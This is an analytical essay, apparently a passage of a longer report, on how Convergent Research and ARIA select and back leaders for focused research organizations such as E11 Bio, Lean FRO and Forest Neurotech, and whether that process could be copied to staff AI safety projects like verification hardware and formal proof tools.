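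The British order seems better for a funder that already knows which field it wants to help, because it pays people to plan and lets the funder see several plans before choosing. The American order is better for an unusual idea that no agency has thought of, or for a founder who won't be available for a few years. Convergent can use both, and a team that isn't chosen in Britain could still look for a donor in the usual way.

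### A second residency

Convergent planned to run "Version 2" of the residency in 2026, according to its advertisement for a partner to lead its British work. The partner would look for ideas across British universities and institutes, recruit founding teams, take them through the residency and help launch new FROs. They would also vote on the boards of several British FROs, so Convergent evidently intends to oversee those as closely as the American ones.

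Two changes from the first round seem likely. Convergent wants the partner to actively recruit founders, which suggests that it won't rely only on an open call. It also hopes to launch FROs with "ARIA and other funders", including UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research. With several funders, a second residency might be able to launch more than one or two FROs.

Convergent's advertisement included no start date, number of places or budget. *Activation Partners*, ARIA's current list of fourteen partner organizations, credits Convergent with running the residency and launching two British FROs, but mentions no second group of teams. The first residency was under way by June of its year. By early December 2026, the second had either started with little publicity or been delayed until 2027.

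## What happened to the leaders and projects after launch

Meridial and Echo Labs launched less than eight months ago, so it is too early to know whether the residency is a good way to pick leaders. The evidence has to come from the American FROs, the oldest of which date from 2021. Several have published results, but it is hard to tell how much credit their leaders deserve, partly because Convergent stays closely involved.

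### Help after launch

Convergent Research's board seats give it a say in an FRO's strategy and sometimes in who runs it. It advertised for a British partner who, as a board member, would remove obstacles, keep milestones in line with the science and the funders' requirements, and "call bullshit when needed". The partner would also help FROs apply for later grants and comply with charity and employment law.

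Convergent also helps FROs hire. In February 2026, it advertised under its own name for a microscopist at E11 Bio, with a salary of $96,000 to $165,000 a year. FROs can use the suppliers and outside specialists Convergent has vetted.

Marblestone and Gamick recommend executive coaches and early recruits from industry because some founders have struggled with management. So the earliest founders presumably started without this help. Marblestone and Gamick don't report how many founders struggled, or whether those with coaches did better.

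The management job at E11 Bio grew quickly. Payne finished his doctorate in 2021, and in December 2024 he credited 16 colleagues in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024). He promised a paper with the full methods for early 2025, but E11 didn't release it until October. The team may have been reluctant to publish imperfect work, or the experiments may have taken longer than he expected.

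Marblestone and Gamick also say that a culture of optimism and commitment "goes far" when an FRO has to change its strategy or staff. Such a culture probably helps morale, but an optimistic team may also keep trying a method that it should abandon, and Convergent's board members have to be willing to tell the team when it should stop.

### Changes of leader and early closures

Marblestone and Gamick mention changes to executive teams but don't name any chief executive who was replaced. Leadership of EvE Bio apparently passed from Busa to Houskeeper, but that doesn't necessarily mean Busa failed. The person who can persuade donors to fund an idea may not be the best person to run a laboratory three years later.

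Payne was still running E11 Bio in May 2026, according to Deep Tech Week's listing. The newsletter *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* names Todd Huffman as a second founder. Deep Tech Week did not list him among the leaders, so he could have left or taken a less prominent role.

It is harder to find out whether any FRO closed early. In April 2026, Convergent Research said it had launched ten FROs in the United States, and its current list has ten American FROs, so none has been dropped from the list. But Convergent could still list an FRO that had shrunk or finished its work, and a team that gave up before launch would never have been listed.

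In autumn 2025, Marblestone and Gamick wrote that they were seeing "the first wave of FRO transitions", but they didn't say which FROs were involved or whether any team had stopped after failing a go/no-go test. If no team ever stops this way, either the projects are less risky than Convergent suggests or its teams find it too hard to quit.

### E11 Bio's hundredfold target

Mapping a brain's wiring means following each neuron's thin branches through a huge stack of images. Software does most of this, but it often breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to correct the mistakes. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in one recent study made more than a million corrections to trace about 1,500 mouse neurons, or over 600 per neuron. A mouse has about 70 million neurons.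 Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites a Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping them all would take about 15 years and cost $10 billion. Cutting that cost a hundredfold would bring it to $100 million.

E11's method, PRISM, gives neurons different labels so that software can tell them apart:

1. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 protein tags. Each neuron picks up a random set of tags, which serves as its barcode.
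2. They put slices of the brain in a gel and swell them to five times their original size, so that a light microscope can show details normally too small for it.
3. Over seven rounds, they stain the tissue with antibodies, photograph it and wash the antibodies off. This shows them the 18 tags and five proteins found at synapses, the connections between neurons.
4. Software uses the barcodes to find the boundaries between neurons, then to rejoin pieces of the same neuron.

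In a pilot study, E11 and three outside laboratories used PRISM on 10 million cubic microns of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. About 80% of the cells had a barcode unique in the sample. When the software used barcodes instead of a single-colour image to find cell boundaries, it followed neurons four times as far before making an error. Rejoining broken pieces doubled that distance, for an eightfold gain overall. The software also detected about 9 million synapses.

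That is a gain in accuracy, but E11's target is lower cost. Payne estimated in 2024 that having people correct the software's mistakes made up more than 95% of the cost of a mouse brain map. He hoped that cheaper microscopes and more efficient software would cut most other costs at least tenfold. The table shows how each $100 of today's cost would change if those savings were achieved and the number of corrections fell by the same factor as the tracing distance rose.

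| Case | Correcting mistakes | Everything else | Total | Reduction in cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Today | $95 | $5 | $100 | — |
| Eight times fewer corrections | $11.90 | $5 | $16.90 | About 6 times |
| Eight times fewer corrections, other costs cut tenfold | $11.90 | $0.50 | $12.40 | About 8 times |
| E11's target | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1 | 100 times |

To reach the target, E11 would have to make correcting mistakes about 190 times cheaper. Even the eightfold saving is probably too high. E11 compared its barcodes with single-colour images from a light microscope, while the Wellcome estimate assumes electron microscopy, which produces different images and different errors. The saving also applies only to neurons that carry the tags.

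E11 also has to work on a much larger scale. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, 50,000 times that of the pilot sample. Payne planned to increase both the volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold a year. At that rate, E11 would reach the volume of a whole brain in 4.7 years, just within the five-year target he gave in December 2024. But the results E11 released ten months later used the same 18 tags he had described then. E11 may have made unpublished progress since the pilot.

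Eighteen tags can form 262,143 combinations, so in a whole mouse brain an average of about 270 neurons would share each barcode. The software only compares pieces that are close together, so two neurons at opposite ends of the brain can have the same barcode without being mistaken for each other.

The 2024 paper *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* argued that electron microscopy was the most reliable near-term way to image a whole mouse brain. It described swelling the tissue as promising, but nobody had a fast, large-scale process for mapping brains that way. E11 has since shown that barcodes can reconnect neurons across gaps in the images, which would help when a slice is lost or damaged. It has not yet shown that it can do this quickly across a whole brain.

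E11 has already given other laboratories its genetic constructs, protocols, code and data. Anyone can download the images from the *E11bio PRISM* page of the Registry of Open Data on AWS. These resources would still be useful if E11 closed before reaching its target, though other laboratories would lose the team that knows the method best. In February, E11 advertised for someone to help extend the method to the whole mouse brain, so it was still building its main product five years after it began.

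### Protein analysis and Lean

Parallel Squared increased the number of samples it can run together nearly 30-fold, which is closer to its target than E11 came to its own with an eightfold gain. The increase is also partly a successful test of Specht and Slavov's 2018 plan, so it supports Convergent's choice of founders who have their own technical plans.

The number of samples isn't enough to judge the method. A biologist would also want to know whether a combined run detects as many proteins in each sample as a separate run, and measures them as accurately. A method that misses rare proteins might work very well for comparing thousands of similar cells but poorly for finding an early sign of disease. Parallel Squared works with academics and contract research companies, and both could test this on their own samples. The companies could also keep offering the method if the institute closed.

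Other FROs have mostly produced data and laboratory methods. Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists that they had released the largest map of interactions between drugs and their targets, which is EvE Bio's subject. He also cited their global atlas of how efficiently the ocean would absorb carbon dioxide if people made its water more alkaline, which is [C]Worthy's subject, and automated laboratories for getting DNA into little-studied organisms, which is Cultivarium's. These FROs have clearly moved beyond planning, but a large dataset may have few users.

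Lean has the best evidence of use. An AI system can produce far more proofs than mathematicians could read, and Lean can reject those with an invalid step. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that Lean had certified an AI system's proof of a long-open problem in quantum computing.

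Marblestone and Gamick think AI systems could also use Lean to prove that software behaves as intended, which would make it more secure. Companies would have a strong reason to pay for that. Convergent Research already lists Harmonic, whose AI writes proofs in Lean, as a funder, but doesn't say what Harmonic paid for.

Lean FRO's original funding should last until about mid-2028. If the FRO closed then, Lean would remain free, but someone else would have to maintain it. De Moura and Ullrich deserve a lot of credit for the software. They were also lucky that AI companies began to need a proof checker just as the FRO had the staff to improve one.

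### Forest Neurotech and Merge Labs

Forest Neurotech launched in October 2023, and Eric Schmidt gave it $14 million, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. It uses ultrasound to detect changes in the brain's blood flow, which researchers use to infer which areas are active. Ultrasound reaches much deeper than implanted electrodes can without damaging tissue, but blood flow is an indirect sign of what neurons are doing.

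The best early evidence for the technique came from Norman's previous laboratory. Caltech's *Ultrasound Enables Less Invasive Brain–Machine Interfaces* describes a study in which he and his colleagues used ultrasound to predict which of eight directions a subject intended to move in. Their predictions were off by less than 40 degrees on average, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. The system also worked from one day to the next without recalibration. These results were a good reason to back Norman, but the FRO didn't produce them.

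Forest's own device, Forest 1, is in a British trial funded by a £6.5 million grant from ARIA. The trial began in March 2025 and will run for three and a half years, according to Digital Health's *Brain implant will be trialled by NHS to help treat neural conditions*. Participants rate words as positive or negative, ignore distracting faces and watch videos meant to make them happy or sad while researchers use the device to observe their brains.

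By July 2026, the researchers had recruited 18 of the planned 20 participants, and seven had finished their visits, according to Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Brain injury survivors reflect on our groundbreaking trial*. The researchers chose people who have had part of the skull removed or replaced with a plate, because an intact skull blocks too much of the ultrasound. The trial can show whether the device is safe and useful for these people, but most others would need surgery before they could use it.

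Two of Forest's three founders, Norman and Aflalo, later co-founded Merge Labs with Sam Altman of OpenAI and three others. Merge announced in January 2026 that it had raised $252 million, 18 times Schmidt's gift to Forest. The company wants to add proteins to neurons so that ultrasound can detect their activity more clearly, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing*. The journalist who wrote that article introduced Norman to Altman around September 2024, less than a year after Forest launched. Norman was then beginning to think about a company that could bring the technology to more people.

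WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* calls Merge a spin-off of Forest and reports that Forest will continue as a nonprofit and work with Merge. It also describes several of Merge's founders as affiliated with Forest, so Norman and Aflalo may be dividing their time.

A favourable explanation is that donors paid for the risky early work and investors took over once it looked promising. Convergent's rules allow such spin-offs, and Convergent Research's *Forest Neurotech* says that Forest plans to share its tools with scientists and doctors.

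Investors put $252 million into Merge, whose work is closely related to Forest's. That doesn't settle whether Forest could have been a start-up from the beginning, because a project that investors liked in 2026 might have found none in 2023. If it could have been, it failed Convergent's own test that no company could do the job. The case for funding Forest with donations also depends on what it still does for the public. If it publishes its trial data and tools, donors will have paid for something a company might have kept to itself, but if its best staff and ideas go to Merge, they will have paid for much of a company's early research.

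Merge co-founder Alex Blania expects its work to take "many years", while Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, citing *Nature*, estimates that it will take decades.

### What the follow-on investment counts

In the same advertisement for a British partner, Convergent said it had raised over $350 million and "catalyzed $300+ million in follow-on investment". It didn't list the follow-on investments or explain why it credited its work for them. The follow-on figure could include money that spin-off companies raised by selling shares, later grants to FROs, or other organizations' spending on using FRO tools.

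Merge may account for most of the follow-on investment. If Convergent counted Merge's whole $252 million, the rest could be as little as $48 million. That would be about 14 cents for every dollar of the $350 million Convergent had raised, compared with about 86 cents including Merge. If Convergent excluded Merge, the other FROs have attracted far more money than they have publicly announced.

Convergent should not get credit for all of Merge's funding, either. Much of Merge's early technology came from the Caltech laboratory of Mikhail Shapiro, another of its founders. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* attributes the investment to the promise of brain-computer interfaces, but OpenAI's chief executive is also one of Merge's founders. OpenAI's investment is therefore weaker evidence of Forest's value than one from an investor with no connection to either organization.

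Follow-on investment also isn't a good measure of whether an FRO has served its purpose. An FRO that gives away a dataset may save a thousand laboratories time and money without attracting any investors. Convergent could report grants, company investment and spending by users separately, and say which FRO each sum relates to.

### How much credit the leaders deserve

Marblestone and Gamick define true success as a "scaled revolution" across a whole field, like the one that followed cheap DNA sequencing. None of these four FROs has achieved that, although Lean has come closest. But Marblestone and Gamick require a worthwhile project only to "point toward" a new way of doing experiments or creating technology. Almost any competent team could meet that standard, so we can't use it to judge whether Convergent chose unusually good leaders.

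A comparison with rejected applicants would be more useful, and it could include the three British teams that finished the residency without an award. If the rejected founders did nearly as well with other funding, Convergent would have less reason to think its selection mattered. If they built very little, lack of money could still be the reason. The comparison would therefore work best with rejected founders who raised a similar amount of money elsewhere, but there may be few of them.

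Convergent could also publish a list of every project it has developed, with each project's original aim and, for those that stopped, the reason. Donors could then tell whether Convergent tends to misjudge people, technical plans or the demand for a tool. Founders might object, but Convergent could leave out their names and still describe what went wrong.

Even with a full list, a reader could not separate a leader's contribution from the effects of the money and the choice of problem. E11's pilot study depended on three outside laboratories and on staff who were already experts in brain imaging and software. Payne deserves credit for recruiting and organizing them, but another capable director with the same budget might have hired similar people.

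A change of leader is a better test of how much a project depends on its leader, because the project and most of the staff stay the same. If Forest finishes its trial and keeps releasing tools while Norman and Aflalo spend more of their time at Merge, its success will have depended less on them than its early history suggests. If Forest stalls, their shift to Merge will be one likely reason, but another could be that Merge hired away Forest's engineers.

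Pierre Azoulay's doubts about expanding independent labs with government money also apply here, because the results of a dozen hand-picked organizations are weak evidence of how a hundred would do. Rodriques describes FROs as "many experiments", which is a fair reply, since nobody could have tested the model without starting some. But an experiment also requires publishing the failures and having something to compare the successes with.

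## Could the same process produce leaders for AI safety projects?

Convergent has explored AI safety, but judging by the descriptions of its twelve FROs, none is mainly devoted to it. In autumn 2025, Marblestone and Gamick wrote that Convergent was investigating FROs for controlling AI systems, biosecurity, cybersecurity and informed democratic debate. The residency team that worked on hardware for governing AI seems to have come closest to launching, but ARIA chose two other teams.

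That team joined a field that already had donors and technical plans. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* was a call for research on devices that would let outsiders check how someone is using AI chips. ARIA had commissioned a three-part study of the idea, including a survey of possible designs by Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It still put its FRO money into ecology and neuroscience.

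In August 2026, Marblestone mentioned a project called Oath Tech. It isn't among the twelve FROs Convergent lists, and saying it grew out of the hardware team would only be a guess. That team, or another like it, may get a second chance in Britain, because ARIA has announced that Convergent's residency will return in 2027.

Convergent Research also included some safety ideas in its Gap Map. One is to build AI scientists that answer questions but have no long-term goals. Another is to measure whether people are losing economic, cultural and political influence to AI. Each entry is only about a sentence long, so a founder would have to work out almost everything else.

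### What the AI donors paid for

Convergent Research's donors include the OpenAI Foundation, Halcyon Futures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All three support work on AI risks, but Convergent doesn't say what their donations funded, and the available evidence doesn't clearly show that the money went to AI safety.

Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant records, lists a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant from January 2022, with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the source of the money. Convergent was about a year old at the time, and its first two FROs were in biology.

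Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has also supported Convergent. It recommended $250,000 for a sequencing roadmap and for non-biological ways to improve biosecurity. Longterm Wiki lists a further $400,000 for biosecurity projects in October 2023. Good Ventures' *Convergent Research — General Support* records a two-year, $1.1 million grant awarded in May 2025. The grant came through Open Philanthropy's Abundance & Growth Fund, not an AI safety programme.

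The OpenAI Foundation's gift could belong to either of two programmes. Zaremba reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, but named no recipients. In September 2026, Mahajan and Trefethen announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in *Public Data for Health*. A safety FRO would suit the first programme, but EvE Bio's map of drugs and their targets would suit the health programme at least as well.

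Halcyon is the most likely of the three to have paid for safety work. It makes grants and helps people start organizations, mainly to reduce risks from AI. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* lists cyber defence, biosecurity and "frontier AI verification and control" among Matican's interests at Halcyon. These are close to the subjects Convergent was investigating.

### The argument for copying the process

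A funder might want Convergent's process to produce leaders for directed safety projects, meaning efforts with a stated deliverable and a team organized around it. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Some safety problems are FRO-shaped.
2. A plan lasting several years can survive the pace of AI progress.
3. People who could lead such projects exist and would leave their jobs.
4. The process would add leaders instead of relabelling people who would have founded something anyway.
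5. Donors will pay before there are results.

Convergent's record in other fields supports some of these five better than others, and AI differs from brain mapping or ocean chemistry in ways that matter for all of them.

### Which safety problems suit an FRO

Hardware for verifying how people use AI is the best candidate. At present an AI company can prove little about how it trained a model without giving outsiders access to the model itself. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who both work on ARIA's safety programme, propose a remedy in IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. Their design would work roughly like this:

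1. A manufacturer seals an AI chip in an enclosure together with a small "guarantee processor".
2. The guarantee processor sits on the chip's data path, so it can observe what the chip is doing.
3. It produces a cryptographic proof of a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used or whether a model passed a safety test.
4. An auditor checks the proof without seeing the model or its training data.
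5. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and disables the chip.

The processor's owners could change the rules later through secure updates. Ammann and Dalrymple think the project needs about $30 million and three years, and suggest running it as either an FRO or a DARPA-style programme. The team would stop at a prototype that works in a realistic setting, then leave industry to develop it from an open specification.

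This plan fits Convergent's criteria well. It needs specialists in chips, cryptography and AI on one team, has a definite end, and would produce results anyone could use. Ammann and Dalrymple also argue that no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives to do the work in time. Cryptography without new hardware could support some of the same claims, but they think it requires far too much computation to be used for AI.

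The difficulty with a guarantee processor is getting anyone to adopt it. A biologist can try a new laboratory method without asking permission, but a prototype processor is of little use unless chip makers and data centres install it. Another funder's announcement, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, gives priority to mechanisms that owners can add to existing chips or install through a software update, because new chips take longer to design. An FRO might have to choose between a more secure design for future chips and a weaker one that works on chips people already own.

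Other verification methods may also make the hardware less necessary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, covers human inspectors and access to a company's staff as well as cryptography and chips. If inspectors proved good enough for the first agreements between governments, a hardware FRO would have solved a less urgent problem than its donors expected.

Tools for formal proof are also partly suitable. AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) describes tools that would let many agents write programs along with mathematical proofs that the programs meet their specifications. One planned component is a database that can reject new entries that lack a valid proof. A team could build that, test it on a real firewall and give it away, much as Lean FRO does with its software.

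Another part of the same programme is much more open-ended. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for describing very different systems, from computer chips to power grids, and compares this goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 theory of databases. An FRO could not reliably schedule such a discovery for its third year. ARIA can fund both kinds of work because it gives grants to many groups instead of hiring everyone into one.

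The tools also have limits. As with Lean, people still have to check that the specification is right. A secure firewall might stop a dangerous AI system from breaking into a water company's computers without making the AI less dangerous.

Convergent's FROs have already built large public datasets, but public data for testing AI systems poses a problem. AI developers may train their models on it, deliberately or not, which makes high scores meaningless. OpenADMET, one of the health projects that Mahajan and Trefethen describe, will run blinded competitions alongside its open datasets. A safety FRO could similarly publish some examples and keep the real test secret, but it would have to keep writing new tests as models improved, which is closer to a permanent service than to a project with an end date.

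Other organizations already do some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes arrangements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards independently, in a secure environment on the company's premises. An excellent dataset could not make up for an outside team's lack of that access, so an FRO would do best to build something that all four organizations could use.

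Alignment theory is the poorest match for Convergent's process. Researchers in the field ask, among other things, what it would mean for a system much more intelligent than people to be safe. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Massachusetts, aims to find precise definitions of safety and prove which kinds of guarantee are possible. It plans to let the leaders of its working groups decide how to organize them. Its founders hope to repeat the success of modern cryptography, which began with unexpected definitions and inventions.

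Such research may well be more important than any chip. But researchers pursuing several questions in one institute have no common plan and can't say when they will finish. If they had to promise a particular theorem by a set date, they would probably choose an easy one. Copying Convergent would therefore give safety research more engineering projects, but not necessarily more people who can find the right questions.

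### Can a plan keep up with AI?

ARIA has already tried to create a nonprofit for AI safety, but AI progress overtook the plan before ARIA had chosen anyone to run the organization. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* offered a single grant of £18 million from the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme and invited responses from people who wanted to develop a new organization. The new team would have trained specialized AI systems to work with the programme's mathematical tools.

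Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model over the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He came to think that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the new team was meant to develop. Shortly before the application deadline, he told colleagues that ARIA would probably fund nobody. They stopped after ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they were continuing.

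According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, that part of the work "has been cancelled as part of a strategic pivot". ARIA moved the £18 million to the proof tools. ARIA lost little by stopping then, but the applicants lost whatever time they had spent on their plans. An FRO founded a year earlier would already have hired its staff by then.

Convergent would point to its flexible milestones, which would help with a setback inside one technical approach. They would help less in a case like ARIA's, where the best response was to stop training models and expand a different kind of work. A director who has hired fifteen machine-learning engineers can't easily turn them into specialists in mathematical logic.

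A better safeguard is to choose projects that become more useful as AI improves. Stronger AI models made ARIA's planned organization unnecessary, but they made proof checkers more valuable because the models began to produce more programs and proofs that needed checking. Before writing a full proposal, a founder could ask whether anyone will still need the product if next year's models are much better than expected.

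Verification hardware would probably still be useful when AI systems are more powerful, since governments would have more reason to check them. But the team might finish too late. Ammann and Dalrymple want the technology ready for the data centres that companies will build over the next few years, which they expect to contain most of the world's AI hardware. The British competition took almost 15 months from the first webinar to the launch of the two FROs. A hardware team that launched with them in April 2026 and needed three years would finish in April 2029, after companies had installed many chips without its device.

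AI could also speed up the team's own work. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Such help should benefit a software project more than a hardware one, because engineers still have to manufacture chips and test the enclosures by physically attacking them.

Political changes can upend a project's plan as quickly as technical ones. The original Safeguarded AI plan relied partly on governments agreeing that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically checked safeguards. Ammann's second reason for changing direction is that a timely agreement has become less likely, and Ammann now aims to make society more resilient instead. Verification hardware also depends on governments or companies wanting it, so its team would need a go/no-go test for demand as well as one for the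 device.

### Would suitable people leave their jobs?

Marblestone and Gamick don't see talent as an obstacle, but they base this view on FROs that mostly recruit biologists, climate scientists and mathematicians. They make one exception, for senior, very highly paid jobs where FROs compete with large technology companies. An AI safety project would compete with those companies for the same people.

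Some people do leave AI companies and start their own organizations. Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to co-found RESI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, Mike McCormick, who founded Halcyon in 2023, says it helped people launch more than 20 organizations and companies in two years.

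McCormick's figure is the most encouraging, but it is his own and includes companies, which, unlike FROs, can offer shares to someone giving up a large salary. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 20 founders are research leads, meaning people able to set a research direction, hire a team and answer for its results. Someone may run a security business very well without being able to tell which line of safety research is worth five years' work.

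There is better evidence of people who can lead small projects. The Alignment Project, a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, has awarded its first 60 grants. The institute puts the total support for alignment research at £27 million. Even if all of it went to the first 60 projects, they would receive an average of £450,000 each, less than a twentieth of the average British FRO award. A good researcher can spend £450,000 with one or two colleagues, which is a different job from directing twenty engineers. Some of the people leading these projects may grow into the larger job, and they would be an obvious group to invite to a residency.

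AVERI's budget gives an idea of what safety staff cost. It wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. That comes to about $464,000 per person each year, including all other expenses. An FRO with $30 million, 20 employees and a five-year life has $300,000 per person each year, which often has to cover laboratory equipment too. If a safety FRO of the same size spent as much per person as AVERI budgeted, its $30 million would last just over three years.

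The planned stock market listings of AI companies may also affect recruitment. Employees who expect valuable shares have a reason to stay until the listing, after which they may be rich enough to leave for a modest salary. A recruiter with a fixed application deadline could miss such people by a few months, as might have happened with de Moura.

None of this measures the shortage of leaders. ARIA expected to fund none of the applicants for its £18 million grant, but Dalrymple attributed this to the falling value of the work, so it isn't clear evidence of a shortage. More useful evidence would be the number of funded leadership posts that safety organizations could not fill, and the reasons candidates gave for refusing them. Until someone collects that evidence, Convergent's experience in other fields is a weak basis for optimism about AI safety.

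### New leaders or people who would found something anyway?

RESI shows how hard it is to credit a selection process with creating leaders. Kalai founded it with Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a well-known cryptographer. They already had ideas, reputations and contacts. If the three had first spent six months in a residency, Convergent could have counted RESI among its successes, even though they would probably have founded it without the residency.

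Brundage is a similar case, and so were the British residents who had already founded start-ups or headed research institutes. A funder that picks the most impressive applicants will tend to pick the people who need its help least. If it picks people with less impressive records, it may add more new leaders, but more of their organizations will fail.

But people who would have founded something anyway would not necessarily have founded what the field needs. RESI's founders chose open-ended theory, and Brundage chose auditing standards. Goldwasser also co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, so she would be a natural adviser to a verification project. A process that introduced such founders to a neglected engineering problem might change what they built.

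Convergent did something like this when it approached de Moura. He would surely have kept working on Lean in some form, but the suggestion of an FRO eventually led to a full-time team with its own funding. In AI safety, the equivalent might be a chip designer who has never considered working on AI governance, or a cryptographer who has a prototype but doesn't want to run a company.

A funder could roughly estimate the effect at almost no cost by asking every finalist to write down what they would do if rejected, then checking a year later what the rejected ones had done. If most had started similar projects with other money, the process was mainly selecting people who would have done so anyway. The winners might also have stayed in their old jobs if rejected, which would be more plausible if most of the rejected finalists had stayed in theirs.

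### Finding, training and backing a lead

People who talk about producing leaders may mean any of three jobs, and Convergent does not do them equally well.

| Job | What it involves | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a lead | Meeting people who understand a problem and want to solve it | Convergent, through interviews, workshops and calls; Halcyon, by approaching accomplished people |
| Training a lead | Practice at choosing research questions and managing staff | MATS, for safety researchers; Convergent, for six months part time |
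| Backing a ready lead | Money, a legal form, a board and help with hiring | Convergent's main work; Halcyon also helps people start organizations |

MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Matican and McCormick mentor people there who want to build organizations. So AI safety already has at least one programme that combines training with help founding an organization.

Convergent Research is strongest at backing people who are almost ready, such as Payne, de Moura and Lee. The British residency relied on Convergent having already chosen people with the necessary expertise and drive, and it didn't teach anyone to do research.

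Copying this process could help AI safety within a year or two if the field has plenty of capable leads who lack an organization, but it won't help much if the field lacks experienced leads. A promising researcher becomes a lead partly by working under a good lead, making decisions and seeing how they turn out, which takes longer than 520 hours. In that case, a funder might do more by paying existing safety groups to give their best people a small team each, then offering those people an FRO.

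### Money before results

Donors will fund safety organizations that have little or nothing to show yet. When Brundage announced AVERI, it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million, from donors including Halcyon and Coefficient Giving. ARIA was willing to give £18 million to an organization that did not yet exist. The two calls for verification hardware offered money for early designs.

The largest sums tend to go to groups with a track record. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents. An FRO might need that much in total, but Redwood was already an established research group, while a new hardware team would be asking for a similar amount based on a plan.

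Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation expects to put $25 billion into AI resilience and life sciences in the coming years. Stan estimates that the next wave of giving will be $40 billion a year, depending on two AI companies' stock market listings. If even 1% of that went to directed safety projects, the $400 million would be enough to start thirteen $30 million FROs a year. Finding that many good teams each year would then be much harder than funding them.

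Money from listings is also risky to plan around, because a listing may be late or raise less than donors expect. A safety FRO that had relied on promised donations would then run short of money partway through its project, as any other FRO would.

An AI safety FRO's funding could create a conflict of interest. The FRO might build a verification device that could reveal an AI company had broken its promises, while depending on a foundation connected to that company. OpenAI's rules for its outside assessors cover conflicts of interest, how disputes are settled and what assessors may publish. An FRO with funding tied to an AI company would need rules at least as strict. It could also look for an anchor donor with no stake in any AI company. A government could meet that condition more easily than many of the philanthropists who care most about AI safety.

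### What ten organizations would take

Nearly 100 groups applied to the British residency, five entered, and ARIA gave two of them a total of £21 million. At the same rates, producing ten safety organizations would take roughly 500 applications, 25 residency teams and £105 million. With two or three people per team, payments to residents would add £1 million to £1.5 million, and staff and events would cost extra.

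The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. It excludes payments to residents because they are very small compared with the awards.

| Assumption | Applicants | Residency teams | Cost of awards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| British rates, with every applicant working on safety | 500 | 25 | £105 million |
| The funder backs every residency team | 200 | 10 | £105 million |
| A general call, in which one residency team in five works on safety | 2,500 | 125 | £525 million, for 50 organizations of which ten work on safety |
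| British rates, with AVERI's two-year budget | 500 | 25 | $130 million |
| British rates, with Ammann and Dalrymple's three-year budget | 500 | 25 | $300 million |

The calculation depends heavily on the number of good applicants. The 2025 call covered topics as different as coral and brain imaging, and only one of the five residency teams worked on AI safety. If safety also made up one-fifth of the applications, about 20 groups proposed safety projects. A funder would then need 25 times as many, and the extra applicants might be weaker, since the most interested people probably applied the first time. But a call devoted to safety, with more money and clearer topics, could attract people who never saw ARIA's call.

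The share of teams that get funded is almost as uncertain. The British rate of two in five reflects ARIA's plans, and the only safety team on record has received no award. One team is too few to estimate a rate for safety projects.

A safety organization may also need a budget of more than £10.5 million. Ammann and Dalrymple's estimate covers only a prototype. AVERI's budget covers two years, and running ten organizations of that size for five years would cost $325 million.

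Training is cheap by comparison. Even if half of the ten leaders would have founded similar organizations anyway, the payments to residents would be only £200,000 to £300,000 for each leader the process added. A funder could afford to train many more teams than it expected to back, as long as it was honest with them about their chances of being backed.

Time could be the tightest limit. With five teams in each residency, 25 teams would need five residencies. Convergent held its first in 2025 and plans the next for 2027. If it held one every two years and gave every place to a safety team starting in 2027, the fifth of these residencies would take place in 2035. A funder who wanted the teams sooner would have to run several groups at once or skip the residency for people who were already prepared.

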